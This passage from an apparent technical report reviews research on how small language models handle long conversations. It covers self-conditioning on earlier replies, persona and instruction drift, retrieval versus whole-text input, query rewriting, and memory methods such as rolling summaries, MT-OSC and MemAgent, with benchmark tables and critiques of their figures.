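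On average, the effect of earlier replies can be small. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 sharded conversations by five models, including Qwen3-14B, and replaced all the earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The score for the final reply rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a set of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when they repeated it to match the length of each original reply, so the gain did not come from shortening the transcript.

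The harm seems to come from particular replies. In 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, the researchers replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64 percent of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of these improvements may be luck, because each conversation had several chances to improve. But the results suggest that deleting everything a model has written is unnecessary if the software can identify which reply caused the trouble.

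### Do longer dialogues show the same decline?

Some models also get worse over many turns in tests with more natural dialogue, but these tests provide little direct evidence about small models. *DIALONG* (Bianchi, Aslan and Saito, 2026) measured how well models remember what people have said. People wrote the 100 conversations it used, which GPT-4 then rewrote and extended to an average of 110 messages each. The model had to identify which of 40 statements about part of a conversation were true.

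The results are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a window of about 4,000 tokens. Both models did well on text inside the window, but their accuracy dropped sharply for text that no longer fit. The paper therefore describes an older problem, even though it appeared in October 2026. An average conversation in the set is about 3,700 tokens long, and the window of Qwen3.5-4B could hold 70 of them. The test shows that 110 messages can be easy to remember, but it doesn't measure how a small model would do with 70 conversations at once.

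*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder skill, deciding at each turn of a conversation whether the user needs help, without waiting for a request. The conversations ran for as many as 60 turns, or about half an hour of speech. The overall score is the average of the model's accuracy on turns where help was needed and its accuracy on turns where it was not, so a model that always stayed silent would score 50.

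| Model | Overall, turns 1–4 | Overall, turns 57–60 | Help needed, turns 1–4 | Help needed, turns 57–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 86.7 | 70.3 | 80.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 81.9 | 68.9 | 88.6 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1 | 60.7 | 27.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 53.6 | 41.7 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.8 | 65.6 | 33.3 | 35.3 |

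GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B mostly failed by staying silent when the user needed help. Gemini 3 Flash increasingly interrupted when the user didn't need help. DeepSeek-V3.2's performance stayed steady, but it missed two-thirds of the users' needs from the start.

Xie and colleagues conclude that smaller models decline more clearly. The table only weakly supports this, because the developers of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 have not disclosed the models' sizes, and Qwen3-30B-A3B is too large to count as small. The late scores are also uncertain. The sessions averaged 39 turns, so many ended long before turn 57, and the last scores seem to be based on only about 100 turns. These scores may also come from conversations that were harder to begin with.

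Xie and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B for this task and combined it with a memory system. Its score fell only from 86.1 to 81.8, so a model of that size can avoid a steep decline.

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could choose the right commands to send to other software, for tasks such as booking travel. The researchers supplied the correct conversation up to each point, so a model's own mistakes could not build up. Claude 3 Haiku did worse in longer conversations, while Nova Micro, made by the researchers' employer, Amazon, did not. Anthropic and Amazon sell these as small models but have not disclosed their parameter counts. The longest category, with at least 11 user turns, has only 25 examples.

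Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in the longer conversations. Alkhouli and colleagues suggest that the correct commands in the history served as examples. If so, good replies make further good replies more likely, which is the reverse of self-conditioning.

*CoReflect* (2026) compared model sizes more directly, scoring how completely models carried out users' tasks. Large and lightweight models were indistinguishable in short conversations, but the gap widened as conversations got longer. This agrees with the running-total results, where small differences in reliability became visible only after many turns. A test with a few turns can therefore make a small model look as good as a large one.

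### Instructions that fade

A model can also stop following an instruction that is still in its window. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues told models in the system prompt to play a character, such as the computer HAL 9000 or a vampire, then held conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut. The seven models included three small ones: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model.

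All the conversations fit within the models' context windows. The longest used 64,000 of Gemma 3 4B's 131,000 tokens and 110,000 of Qwen3-4B's 262,000. Yet the models gradually stopped sounding like their characters and showed less knowledge of the characters' lives. This happened faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they asked the character about itself.

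The models stayed coherent but went back to the way they normally write. By the final round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from the model's ordinary ones had fallen by 41 percent. This can have benefits, since models playing a character became more likely to refuse harmful requests as the conversation went on. But a model told to tutor by asking questions might start giving the answers instead.

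Larger models lost less of their character, but even the largest lost a significant amount. The comparison covers two sizes in each of three model families, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it provides better evidence about the effect of size than most of the dialogue tests do.

*SEQUOR* (2026) tested models over 50 turns and found that they also became less likely to follow everyday instructions, even a single one given in the first turn. When users added or replaced instructions at random points, accuracy fell by an average of 27 percent between the first turn and the last. Some of that drop may come from having more instructions to follow by the end.

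One explanation for drift is that the instruction gets a smaller share of attention as the transcript grows. Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed this in 2024 after finding significant drift within eight rounds, according to the review in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). But declining attention is unlikely to be the only cause. *DIAL* (2026) tested a method that produces a desired trait by adjusting the model's internal state at every token, so the trait does not depend on attention to an earlier instruction. The trait lasted better than with a prompt alone, but it still weakened over ten turns.

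The model's own replies may be another cause. Once it has ignored an instruction a few times, the transcript contains examples of ignoring it that it may copy. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test with spoken conversations, supports this indirectly. The earlier replies in its conversation histories all followed the user's instructions, and models followed those instructions as well or better in longer conversations. If the same is true of small models, it would help to regenerate a reply that breaks an instruction before going on, so that the bad example does not stay in the transcript.

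## When does retrieval help a small model?

Retrieval means searching a text and giving the model only the passages that seem relevant. It helps a small model most when the text is long and the answer is in one or two places. On questions about long documents, Qwen3-1.7B did clearly better with a few retrieved passages than with the whole text, while a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family did slightly better with the whole text. Retrieval is poorly suited to questions about an entire document. It can also fail in a chat when the user's latest message is a bad search query.

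### How retrieval works

The software first cuts the text into passages of a few hundred tokens. These often overlap a little, so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. An embedding model, usually much smaller than the chat model, then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its training gives texts about the same subject similar vectors. When the user asks a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the software compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*:

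similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by their lengths keeps the score between −1 and 1.

Many systems also run a keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, which gives higher scores to passages containing the question's rarer words. This helps with names and part numbers, which embeddings can fail to distinguish. A reranker, another small model, then rescores each of the best candidates by processing it together with the question. This is more accurate than comparing vectors but too slow for the whole collection. Finally, the software puts the top few passages into the model's input with the question.

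A 100,000-token collection of recipes, cut into 500-token passages without overlap, makes 200 passages. If the software retrieves eight, the model reads 4,000 tokens, or 4 percent of the text. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, the key-value cache shrinks from 12.2 GiB to about 0.5 GiB. But if the software runs on a laptop with a default 4K window, those eight passages leave almost no room for the question and the answer.

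### An upper limit on accuracy

Every right answer either draws on the retrieved evidence or does without it. This gives an upper limit:

*P*(right) ≤ *P*(found) × *P*(used | found) + *P*(known)

*P*(found) is the chance that the retrieved passages contain all the evidence the question needs. *P*(used | found) is the chance that the model gets the right answer from that evidence. *P*(known) is the chance that the model could have answered correctly without the evidence, from its training or by a lucky guess. The real figure can be lower, because some questions count towards both terms and because bad passages can lead a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

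Suppose the search finds the evidence for 80 percent of questions, the model uses that evidence correctly 70 percent of the time, and the model could answer 10 percent of questions without it. The model will then answer at most 66 percent correctly. Perfect search would raise this limit to 80 percent and perfect reading would raise it to 90 percent, so in this case improving the model's reading would help more than improving the search. A developer can decide which to improve by checking whether the evidence was in the input for each wrong answer.

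### Retrieval or the whole text?

Early comparisons between retrieval and giving the model the whole text produced conflicting results. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, found that large models did consistently better with the whole text, at a higher cost, while other studies from the same period favoured retrieval. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LaRA*, attribute much of the conflict to the tests. Some used documents that averaged only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens, so 20 retrieved passages could cover most of the text. Another removed the middle of documents that were too long for the model, which probably sometimes removed the answer too.

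LaRA has 2,326 questions about novels, financial reports and academic papers, with texts close to either 32K or 128K tokens. Some questions ask for a single fact, some require reasoning and some compare distant parts of the text. The rest have no answer in the text, and the model should say so. For retrieval, the model received five passages of 600 tokens each. The table shows the results at 128K. The last two columns average the published scores for the three answerable kinds of question.

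| Model | Whole text, all | Retrieval, all | Whole text, answerable | Retrieval, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9 | 49.4 | 39.8 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 56.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 15.2 | 53.3 | 15.4 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.7 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 59.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that weaker models gain more from retrieval, which holds for the two Qwen models but not for Llama. With Qwen, retrieval has a 7-point advantage at 7 billion parameters and a small disadvantage at 72 billion. With Llama, the 70B model gained as much as the 3B, and the 8B gained almost nothing. Mistral Nemo gained 38 points, mostly because it handles 128K tokens so badly.

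Much of retrieval's lead comes from the unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 71 percent of them with retrieval and 43 percent with the whole text, probably because five passages offer less material for a plausible wrong answer. On the answerable questions, Qwen did equally well both ways, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 6 points higher with the whole text. At 32K tokens, both models scored 4 to 6 points higher overall with the whole text. Retrieval therefore doesn't always help a small model whose window comfortably holds the document.

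A newer comparison, *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows a clearer trend. It tested Qwen3 models on part of LaRA and graded each answer from 0 to 4. The first three score columns show results with thinking mode off.

| Qwen3 model | Whole text | Retrieval | Retrieval's lead | Lead with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 2.13 | 2.70 | +0.57 | +0.60 |
| 4B | 2.89 | 3.08 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
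| 8B | 2.98 | 3.13 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| 30B | 3.37 | 3.18 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| 235B | 3.46 | 3.32 | −0.14 | −0.18 |

In the Qwen3 family, the advantage of retrieval shrinks as model size increases, then reverses. Size may not be the only reason, because the two largest models are updated versions from July 2025 and the smaller ones apparently are not. The original Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have native windows of 32K tokens, which puts them at a disadvantage on a 128K document.

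Results on LongBench v2 are less regular. With thinking off, retrieval raised the 1.7B model's score from 29 to 34 percent, lowered the 8B model's from 40 to 36, and raised the 30B model's from 40 to 42. Differences this small could be due to chance. Retrieval's advantage tends to shrink as models grow, but it depends more on how well a particular model handles long input than on its parameter count.

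Software can also choose between retrieval and the whole text for each question. In the tests on LaRA with thinking off, the 1.7B model answered 18 percent of questions better with the whole text than with retrieval, and the 8B model 31 percent. Self-Route tries retrieval first and supplies the whole text only if the model replies that it can't answer. This lowered small models' scores. The 1.7B model's score fell from 2.70 with retrieval alone to 2.22, probably because the whole text was the input it handled worst.

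Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose in advance whether to use retrieval, based on details such as the document's type, length and opening lines. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, this improved on retrieval alone by at most 0.09 points out of 4, which may not justify the extra step.

### How many passages, and in what order?

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the evidence is among them, but it also adds text that the model has to ignore. When Li and colleagues increased the number of passages from 5 to 30, Qwen2.5-72B kept improving, while Qwen2.5-7B did best with an intermediate number and then got worse. This is consistent with the best context length differing between models. Very short and very long passages both lowered scores, though passage length mattered less than the number retrieved.

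*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) tested small models on questions about research papers and also reports that longer and noisier inputs hurt small models more than large ones. An amount of retrieved text that works for a large model is therefore likely to be too much for a small one.

Retrieval software often lists passages with the best match first. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) put the passages back in their original document order. This matched or beat two more elaborate systems on several tests. The method is easy to try, and it keeps a correction after the statement it corrects.

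### Can small models use what the search finds?

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) suggests that small models mostly can't use retrieved passages. Pandey first tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions without passages, to separate what each model knew from what it didn't. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B received a passage containing the correct answer. It correctly answered only 14.6 percent of the questions it had previously got wrong, and it failed on 42 percent of those it had previously got right. With passages from an ordinary search, the figures were 8.0 and 51.2 percent.

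The net effect depends on how much the model knew to begin with:

net change = share unknown × gain − share known × loss

Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5 percent of the questions correctly without retrieval. With ordinary search, it got 8.0 percent of the remaining questions right but missed 51.2 percent of those it had answered correctly before, a net loss of about 3 points (0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2). The same calculation gives a gain of 4.2 points when the passages were chosen to contain the answer.

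However, those passages may not have been useful. Pandey searched a random 2 percent of Wikipedia for passages containing the words of the answer. A sample that size would include the article that answers a given question about one time in fifty, yet 76 percent of the questions had a match. Many of the matches must have been coincidences, such as the right name or year in an unrelated article. About a quarter of the 7B model's failures were refusals to answer, which may have been the correct response to the passage. The study is better evidence that irrelevant passages can stop a small model from giving answers it learned in training than that it can't use relevant passages.

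Other results are more encouraging. On LaRA's single-fact questions about 128K-token documents, the four small models answered 69 to 74 percent correctly with five retrieved passages, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4o. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B the evidence that Qwen3-32B had found for 926 questions, and the small model answered 74.7 percent correctly. They compare this with 47.9 percent for a trained 1.7B model that did its own searching. The comparison overstates the gain, because the 32B model had answered all 926 questions correctly, while the 47.9 percent appears to come from an unfiltered set. Even so, the small model could not have answered three-quarters of the questions correctly if it were unable to use retrieved text.

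### Where retrieval fails

Retrieval is weakest when the evidence is spread across several passages. If a search has an 80 percent chance of finding each passage, independently of the others, it will find both passages 64 percent of the time when two are needed, and all four only 41 percent of the time when four are needed. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collection of 609 news articles, where searches found at least one relevant passage far more reliably than all of them. The paper tested only larger models, but the search step is the same whichever model reads the results.

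Llama 3.1 8B did worse with retrieval on LaRA's comparison questions. At 128K tokens, it answered 40.9 percent of them correctly with the whole text and 22.3 percent with retrieval. Often the question described one side of the comparison in detail and barely mentioned the other, so the search had little information for finding the second side.

A question about a whole document is harder still. "How many of these recipes contain peanuts?" may depend on all 200 passages, but the model receives only eight. It can still produce a number, and nothing in its input would show that the number is too low. LaRA may overstate how well retrieval handles such questions, because most of its own questions come from a segment of about 10,000 tokens or a pair of smaller ones. The benchmark paper *GSM-∞* reports that retrieval equals or beats long-context models on most existing long-context tests, which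 suggests that many of those tests also need only a small part of the text.

Splitting a document into passages can also separate a passage from the information that identifies it. A paragraph stating that "revenue rose 12 percent" is useless if the company's name appears only in the title. Banerjee and colleagues found that retrieval worked poorly on questions that identified a research paper by its author or a few words of its title. One remedy is to add the document's title and section heading to each passage. They tested a version that restores titles and abstracts around the retrieved text.

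Similarity search matches passages by topic, so it can return passages that are on topic but mislead the model. If a user says they are allergic to peanuts and later corrects this to cashews, both messages match a question about allergies, and the outdated one may match it better. A good search engine returns more of these misleading passages than a bad one. A reranker helps only if it can tell which statement is current, so the software should also label passages with their dates or turn numbers.

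### Searching during a conversation

The question "How long does the second option you gave take to cook?" is clear in conversation, but a search using only that message has no dish name to match. The usual solution is to have a language model rewrite the message as a standalone query, such as "cooking time for sesame noodles with tofu", before the search.

Small models can rewrite conversational questions as search queries well after training for it, but many do it badly without that training. *ConvSearch-R1* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a BM25 search put the right passage in its top ten results on two tests. The harder test, TopiOCQA, has conversations that keep changing topic.

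| Search query | TopiOCQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|
| User's message as written | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten by Qwen2.5-3B | 17.3 | 42.3 |
| Rewritten by a person | – | 62.7 |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 59.6 | 77.2 |
| Rewritten by Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 57.8 | 76.3 |

The training rewarded a model whenever its query moved the right passage up the search results. The trained models' queries worked better than those written by people, who aim for a readable question. A search engine does better when the query includes words the answer is likely to contain, even if the query reads awkwardly.

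A rewrite can also lose information from the original message. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition on retrieval for conversations, combined the user's last message with its rewrite in the search query, which worked better than using either alone. GPT-5.2 wrote those rewrites, so the result may not hold for a small model, but including the original message is an easy safeguard against a bad rewrite.

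A system can search with all the user's messages without rewriting them. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* compared this with searching for only the latest message, using ten models that included Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The questions arrived in pieces over several turns. By the last turn, searching with all the messages found 51 percent of the supporting passages, while searching with only the latest found 43 percent. Searching with the complete question in one message found 57 percent. With BM25, however, the final answers were better when the search used only the latest message. Joining the user's messages leaves out the model's replies, so it would not help when the user refers to one, as in "the second option you gave".

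Even when the search found every supporting passage for both the conversation and the complete question, answers scored 11.6 points lower (out of 100) in the conversation. Restating the earlier messages removed the loss for some search methods, all of which first had a language model pick out names or keywords from the query. For the others, it only reduced the loss.

Retrieved passages also take up space that the conversation needs. If each turn adds 500 tokens of dialogue and 4,000 tokens of passages, and the software keeps them all, a window of 131,072 tokens is full after 29 turns instead of 262. *REFRAG* (2025) describes a case where the software had to cut the conversation history to fit a Llama model's 4K window, losing information that later questions needed. Deleting the passages after the model replies avoids most of this loss, provided the software can search for them again.

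### Searching more than once

A model can also run its own searches, reading the results of each search before choosing the next. This suits questions where one fact leads to another, such as the birthplace of a film's director. The model first searches for the director's name, then uses it to search for the birthplace.

Without special training, small models tend to search too little. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B knew less than larger models but also searched less often, and it often guessed instead. They fine-tuned it on examples from Qwen3-32B, keeping only those in which the larger model looked up every fact instead of relying on memory. HotpotQA questions usually need two linked facts, while BrowseComp-Plus requires long and difficult searches. Scores are out of 100 and measure overlap with the correct answer.

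| Model | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to always search | 57.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.3 | 21.0 |

The training raised the 1.7B model to the 8B's level on questions about linked facts and increased its searches per question from 1.7 to 2.5. Ordinary training on the 32B model's examples, including those where it answered from memory, reached only 47.9 on HotpotQA. On difficult searches, the trained model stayed well behind the 8B, and even the 32B did poorly. A separate language model also helped the small models by condensing the search results before they read them.

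It is risky to let a small model skip searches when its confidence is high. When the trained 1.7B model answered from memory alone for the 5 percent of queries where its confidence was highest, its score fell by 4.8 points. Qwen3-32B lost only 0.6 points when it did this for 10 percent of queries.

Repeated search also works for conversations. In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to rewrite a message as a search query, read the top five passages, and write a better query, up to five times. The trained model first worked out what the user meant. It then wrote an imaginary passage that might answer the question, using words from the passages it had found, and searched for similar text.

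On TopiOCQA, this raised the mean reciprocal rank from 34.3 with a single search to 41.4. (Each question scores 100 divided by the rank of the right passage, so 100 for first place and 50 for second.) The share of questions with the right passage in the top ten hardly changed, at 59 to 60 percent. Repeated search therefore mostly moved the right passage higher, which helps a small model that does best with few passages. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 9.7 even with several searches, and searching once with its rewrite of the question worked barely better than searching with the user's own words. Some of those failures were probably errors in how it formatted its commands.

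*Beyond Stochastic Exploration* (2026) reports that trained search agents with 7 and 32 billion parameters matched or beat leading large models on linked questions. The large models used standard retrieval, so the comparison shows the value of repeated search more than the strength of small models. Long searches can also use up the context window, since every result takes up space. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which describes small tool-use models, says that deep-search tasks need more context than its 8-billion-parameter model can natively hold.

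## What do summaries and stored memories keep and lose?

Software can make room in a context window by replacing old conversation with something shorter, such as a summary or a list of facts. Summaries tend to keep general preferences and lose specific details. Qwen2.5-7B answered 90 percent of questions about a conversation correctly when it had the full text, but 43 percent after one round of summarising. Lists of facts can keep more if the software updates them when the user corrects something. Small models can write usable summaries, especially after being trained to.

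### Four ways to shorten a conversation

A hypothetical conversation has reached 40 turns of 500 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens in total. In turn 3, the user mentions a peanut allergy, and in turn 20, the user says the allergy is actually to cashews. In turn 41, the user asks for a noodle recipe.

Keeping only recent turns takes the least computation. If the software keeps the last eight turns, the history is 4,000 tokens long and contains neither message about the allergy. It would have to keep the last 21 to include the correction.

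With a rolling summary, a model reads the previous summary and the latest turns, then writes a new summary that replaces both. If it writes a 500-token summary every eight turns, it will have written five by turn 40. The third covers turns 17 to 24 and should change peanuts to cashews. If the model misses that correction, later summaries will keep listing peanuts, and nothing in its input will contradict them.

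A fact store keeps separate notes, which a model extracts from each turn. *LoCoMo*, a test of memory for long conversations, includes notes like these, and *MemMark* (2026) reports that they average 19.2 tokens. One 20-token note per turn would add up to 800 tokens over 40 turns. If the software only adds notes, the store keeps both the outdated allergy and the current one, and the model needs turn numbers or dates to distinguish them. Alternatively, the model can reread the earlier notes at each turn and replace any that are out of date, which adds 15,600 tokens of reading over the conversation.

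Token deletion shortens the original text by using a small model to estimate how predictable each token is, then deleting the most predictable ones. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) warn in *MT-OSC* that this can change the meaning of a short conversation, where a lot may depend on a negation or a correction. For example, "cashews, not peanuts" means something else without "not". Some versions also repeat the deletion for every new question, so the software can't reuse its cache.

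| Method | History at turn 41 (tokens) | Extra tokens read | What happens to the allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20,000 | 0 | Both messages remain |
| Last eight turns | 4,000 | 0 | Both are lost |
| Rolling summary | 500 | 22,000 | Cashews remain if three summaries in a row include them |
| Fact store | 800 | 20,000 to 35,600 | Both remain, or cashews replace peanuts |
| Deleting half the tokens | 10,000 | 20,000 | Both probably remain, perhaps without "not" |

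Summarising can save more processing than it adds. Without caching, resending the full history means processing 410,000 tokens over the 40 turns. With the rolling summary, the total is about 130,000, including the summarising itself.

### How much survives repeated summarising?

*ConCise* (2026) points out that each new summary depends on the last one, so information about an early fact can't increase unless the fact comes up again. For illustration, if a detail had a 95 percent chance of surviving each rewrite of the summary, its chance of surviving ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Notes that the software never rewrites don't lose details this way.

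In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss with Qwen2.5-7B. They generated ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens and wrote 1,146 questions about them. In each round, they cut the text to a sixth of its length and added about 60,000 tokens of new conversation on the same project. They then asked the model the original questions again.

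| Subject of the question | No conversation | Full conversation | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the user likes to work | 31.8 | 91.1 | 62.0 |
| Lessons from earlier errors | 9.1 | 93.0 | 36.3 |
| Facts about the project | 7.7 | 89.3 | 31.5 |
| All questions | 11.8 | 90.1 | 36.8 |

Most of the loss came in the first round, when the overall score fell to 43.2 percent. If we subtract the score the model got without any conversation, the first round kept 40 percent of the benefit, and each of the next two kept about 89 percent of what remained. A single survival rate therefore fits poorly, and details that make it into the first summary seem much more likely to last. Some of the loss may also come from the model missing details that the summary kept, since 60,000 tokens of newer text followed it.

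Larger models lose details too. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to keep all safety rules when it summarised, kept 53 percent of them after one round and 10 percent after five. On average, it lost about a third of the remaining rules in each later round.

Exact values are especially easy to lose. In an example from *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a summary might say that a drug works against several related proteins but omit the measurements that distinguish them. *KV-LTM* (2026) cites a test in which compressing 2,000 structured facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length lost 60 percent of the facts.

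Summarising shorter stretches of text may help preserve instructions that users mention in passing. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), summaries of 10,000-token histories from one set of agent conversations kept about 90 percent of these instructions, but summaries of longer histories kept a smaller share. In a comparison by type of instruction, the best result for any type was 36 percent. A compressor based on BERT, an older model that labels text instead of writing it, kept none. However, summarising shorter stretches means rewriting the summary more often.

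### MT-OSC

MT-OSC condenses a chat in the background. After four turns, a separate model, the condenser, rewrites them as one short exchange between user and assistant. The chat model still receives the original text for turn 5, so the user doesn't have to wait for the condenser. From turn 6, it receives the condensed exchange plus any newer turns. After turn 7, the condenser combines the condensed exchange with turns 5 to 7, and it repeats this every three turns.

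The condenser's prompt includes examples of when to keep the user's exact words, merge messages or drop irrelevant ones. It also keeps the user's statements separate from the assistant's. In one maths problem, the user said that Elvis drove west for five hours, and the assistant guessed a speed of 60 miles per hour. MT-OSC left this guess out of the user's part, but an ordinary summary included it there, where a model could treat it as a fact given in the problem.

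To avoid condensation that looks risky, the software keeps the original text if the user has written more than 1,000 tokens over four turns and the assistant's replies share more than 20 percent of their new vocabulary on average. Without this rule, scores on table captions fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

In a paper in the Findings of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, Singh and colleagues tested the method on 752 conversations with 4 to 12 user turns. The conversations came from ten datasets, of which six were the sharded tasks from Laban and colleagues and four were from MT-Eval, a set of multi-turn tests. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B was both the chat model and the condenser.

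| Task | Full history | MT-OSC | Tokens, full history | Tokens, MT-OSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (%) | 81.1 | 86.8 | 165 | 124 |
| Maths (%) | 83.5 | 84.8 | 1,260 | 354 |
| Code (%) | 74.7 | 77.3 | 539 | 272 |
| Database queries (%) | 77.0 | 79.4 | 105 | 104 |
| Remembering an instruction (%) | 94.2 | 92.2 | 1,258 | 562 |
| Questions about one document (out of 10) | 8.61 | 7.90 | 873 | 648 |
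| Refining an answer (out of 10) | 5.39 | 5.35 | 1,663 | 1,342 |

The other three datasets are missing from the table because MT-OSC left their histories unchanged. Where it condensed the history, it saved 19 to 72 percent of the history tokens, or 41 percent on average. The saving was statistically significant, but the overall change in performance was not. These counts exclude the tokens the condenser itself used, though the total including them was still lower as chats got longer.

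Singh and colleagues also tested 13 chat models on conversations of at least six turns. Average accuracy rose from 80 to 83 percent. But on questions about a document supplied in the first turn, ratings fell for all 13 models. This makes sense because the condenser has to shorten the document before the user asks the next question.

None of the 13 models is known to have fewer than 20 billion parameters. The closest is probably gpt-oss-20b, just over that limit. The weaker of the two gpt-oss models, presumably this one, was the only model whose average accuracy fell, from 77 to 76 percent. GPT-4.1 nano, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, improved from 70 to 77 percent. All the condensers were large, so the results don't show whether a small model could do the condensing.

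Part of the gain may come from removing the model's earlier replies, which Zheng and colleagues found harmful in sharded conversations. Singh and colleagues didn't test deleting only those replies, but they did test keeping only the last four turns. That lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on tool calls from 61.5 to 51.9 percent, while MT-OSC raised it to 69.2 percent.

The tests are also short. In a 12-turn chat, the condenser rewrites the earliest turns at most three times. In the 40-turn example, it would rewrite the turn 3 message 13 times. If the message had a 95 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have about a 51 percent chance of surviving all 13.

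### MemAgent

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to read long documents in pieces. At each step, the model receives the question, the next 5,000 tokens and a memory of up to 1,024 tokens. It then writes a new memory that replaces the old one. After the last piece, it answers from the question and the memory alone. Each step fits in a window of 8K tokens.

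The training rewarded a model for a correct final answer and gave the same credit to every memory update that led to it. The training texts were at most 60,000 tokens long. The test placed the evidence for HotpotQA questions among unrelated Wikipedia articles.

| Model | 7K | 112K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 32.8 | 1.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, million-token version | 61.7 | 51.6 | 0.0 | – |
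| Qwen2.5-7B with eight retrieved passages | 75.0 | 74.2 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| MemAgent 7B | 81.3 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| MemAgent 14B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |

The test set seems to have 128 questions per length, so each of the higher scores has a standard error of three to four points. MemAgent's loss over a 500-fold increase in length is small by comparison. Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B could take in only about 120,000 tokens, so its score at 896K mostly reflects the text it couldn't take in.

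At 3.5 million tokens, the model updates its memory about 700 times. If a fact had a 95 percent chance of surviving each update, one from the middle of the text would almost certainly be lost. The trained models must therefore have kept relevant facts through more than 99.9 percent of updates. They had the advantage of being given the question at the start, whereas a chat summariser has to keep or drop a user's peanut allergy before anyone asks for a recipe.

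A model can discard a fact too soon even when it knows the question. In one example, it had to name the younger brother of an episode's guest star. The model read that Brian Doyle-Murray was Bill Murray's older brother, but left this fact out of its memory because it did not yet know that Doyle-Murray was in the episode. It learned of his role 72 pieces of text later and couldn't go back to the earlier piece.

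The procedure depended on training. Without training, it still beat ordinary reading on this test but did much worse as the text got longer. On five other question-answering sets, the untrained procedure helped little or lowered scores. The trained 7B model averaged 48.2 percent on those sets, compared with 34.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B reading the text directly.

The paper overstates MemAgent's advantage over retrieval on the same five sets. It gives 39.4 percent as the best retrieval average for the 14B model, but that is the sum of five scores divided by six instead of five. The correct average is 47.3 percent, compared with 51.0 for MemAgent. For the 7B model, the corrected retrieval average is 36.7 percent, still well below MemAgent's.

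*SkyRL-Agent* (2025) describes a separate implementation with Qwen3-8B. Its tests went up to 112,000 tokens, so they can't confirm the results at millions of tokens.

### Full history, summaries and fact stores compared

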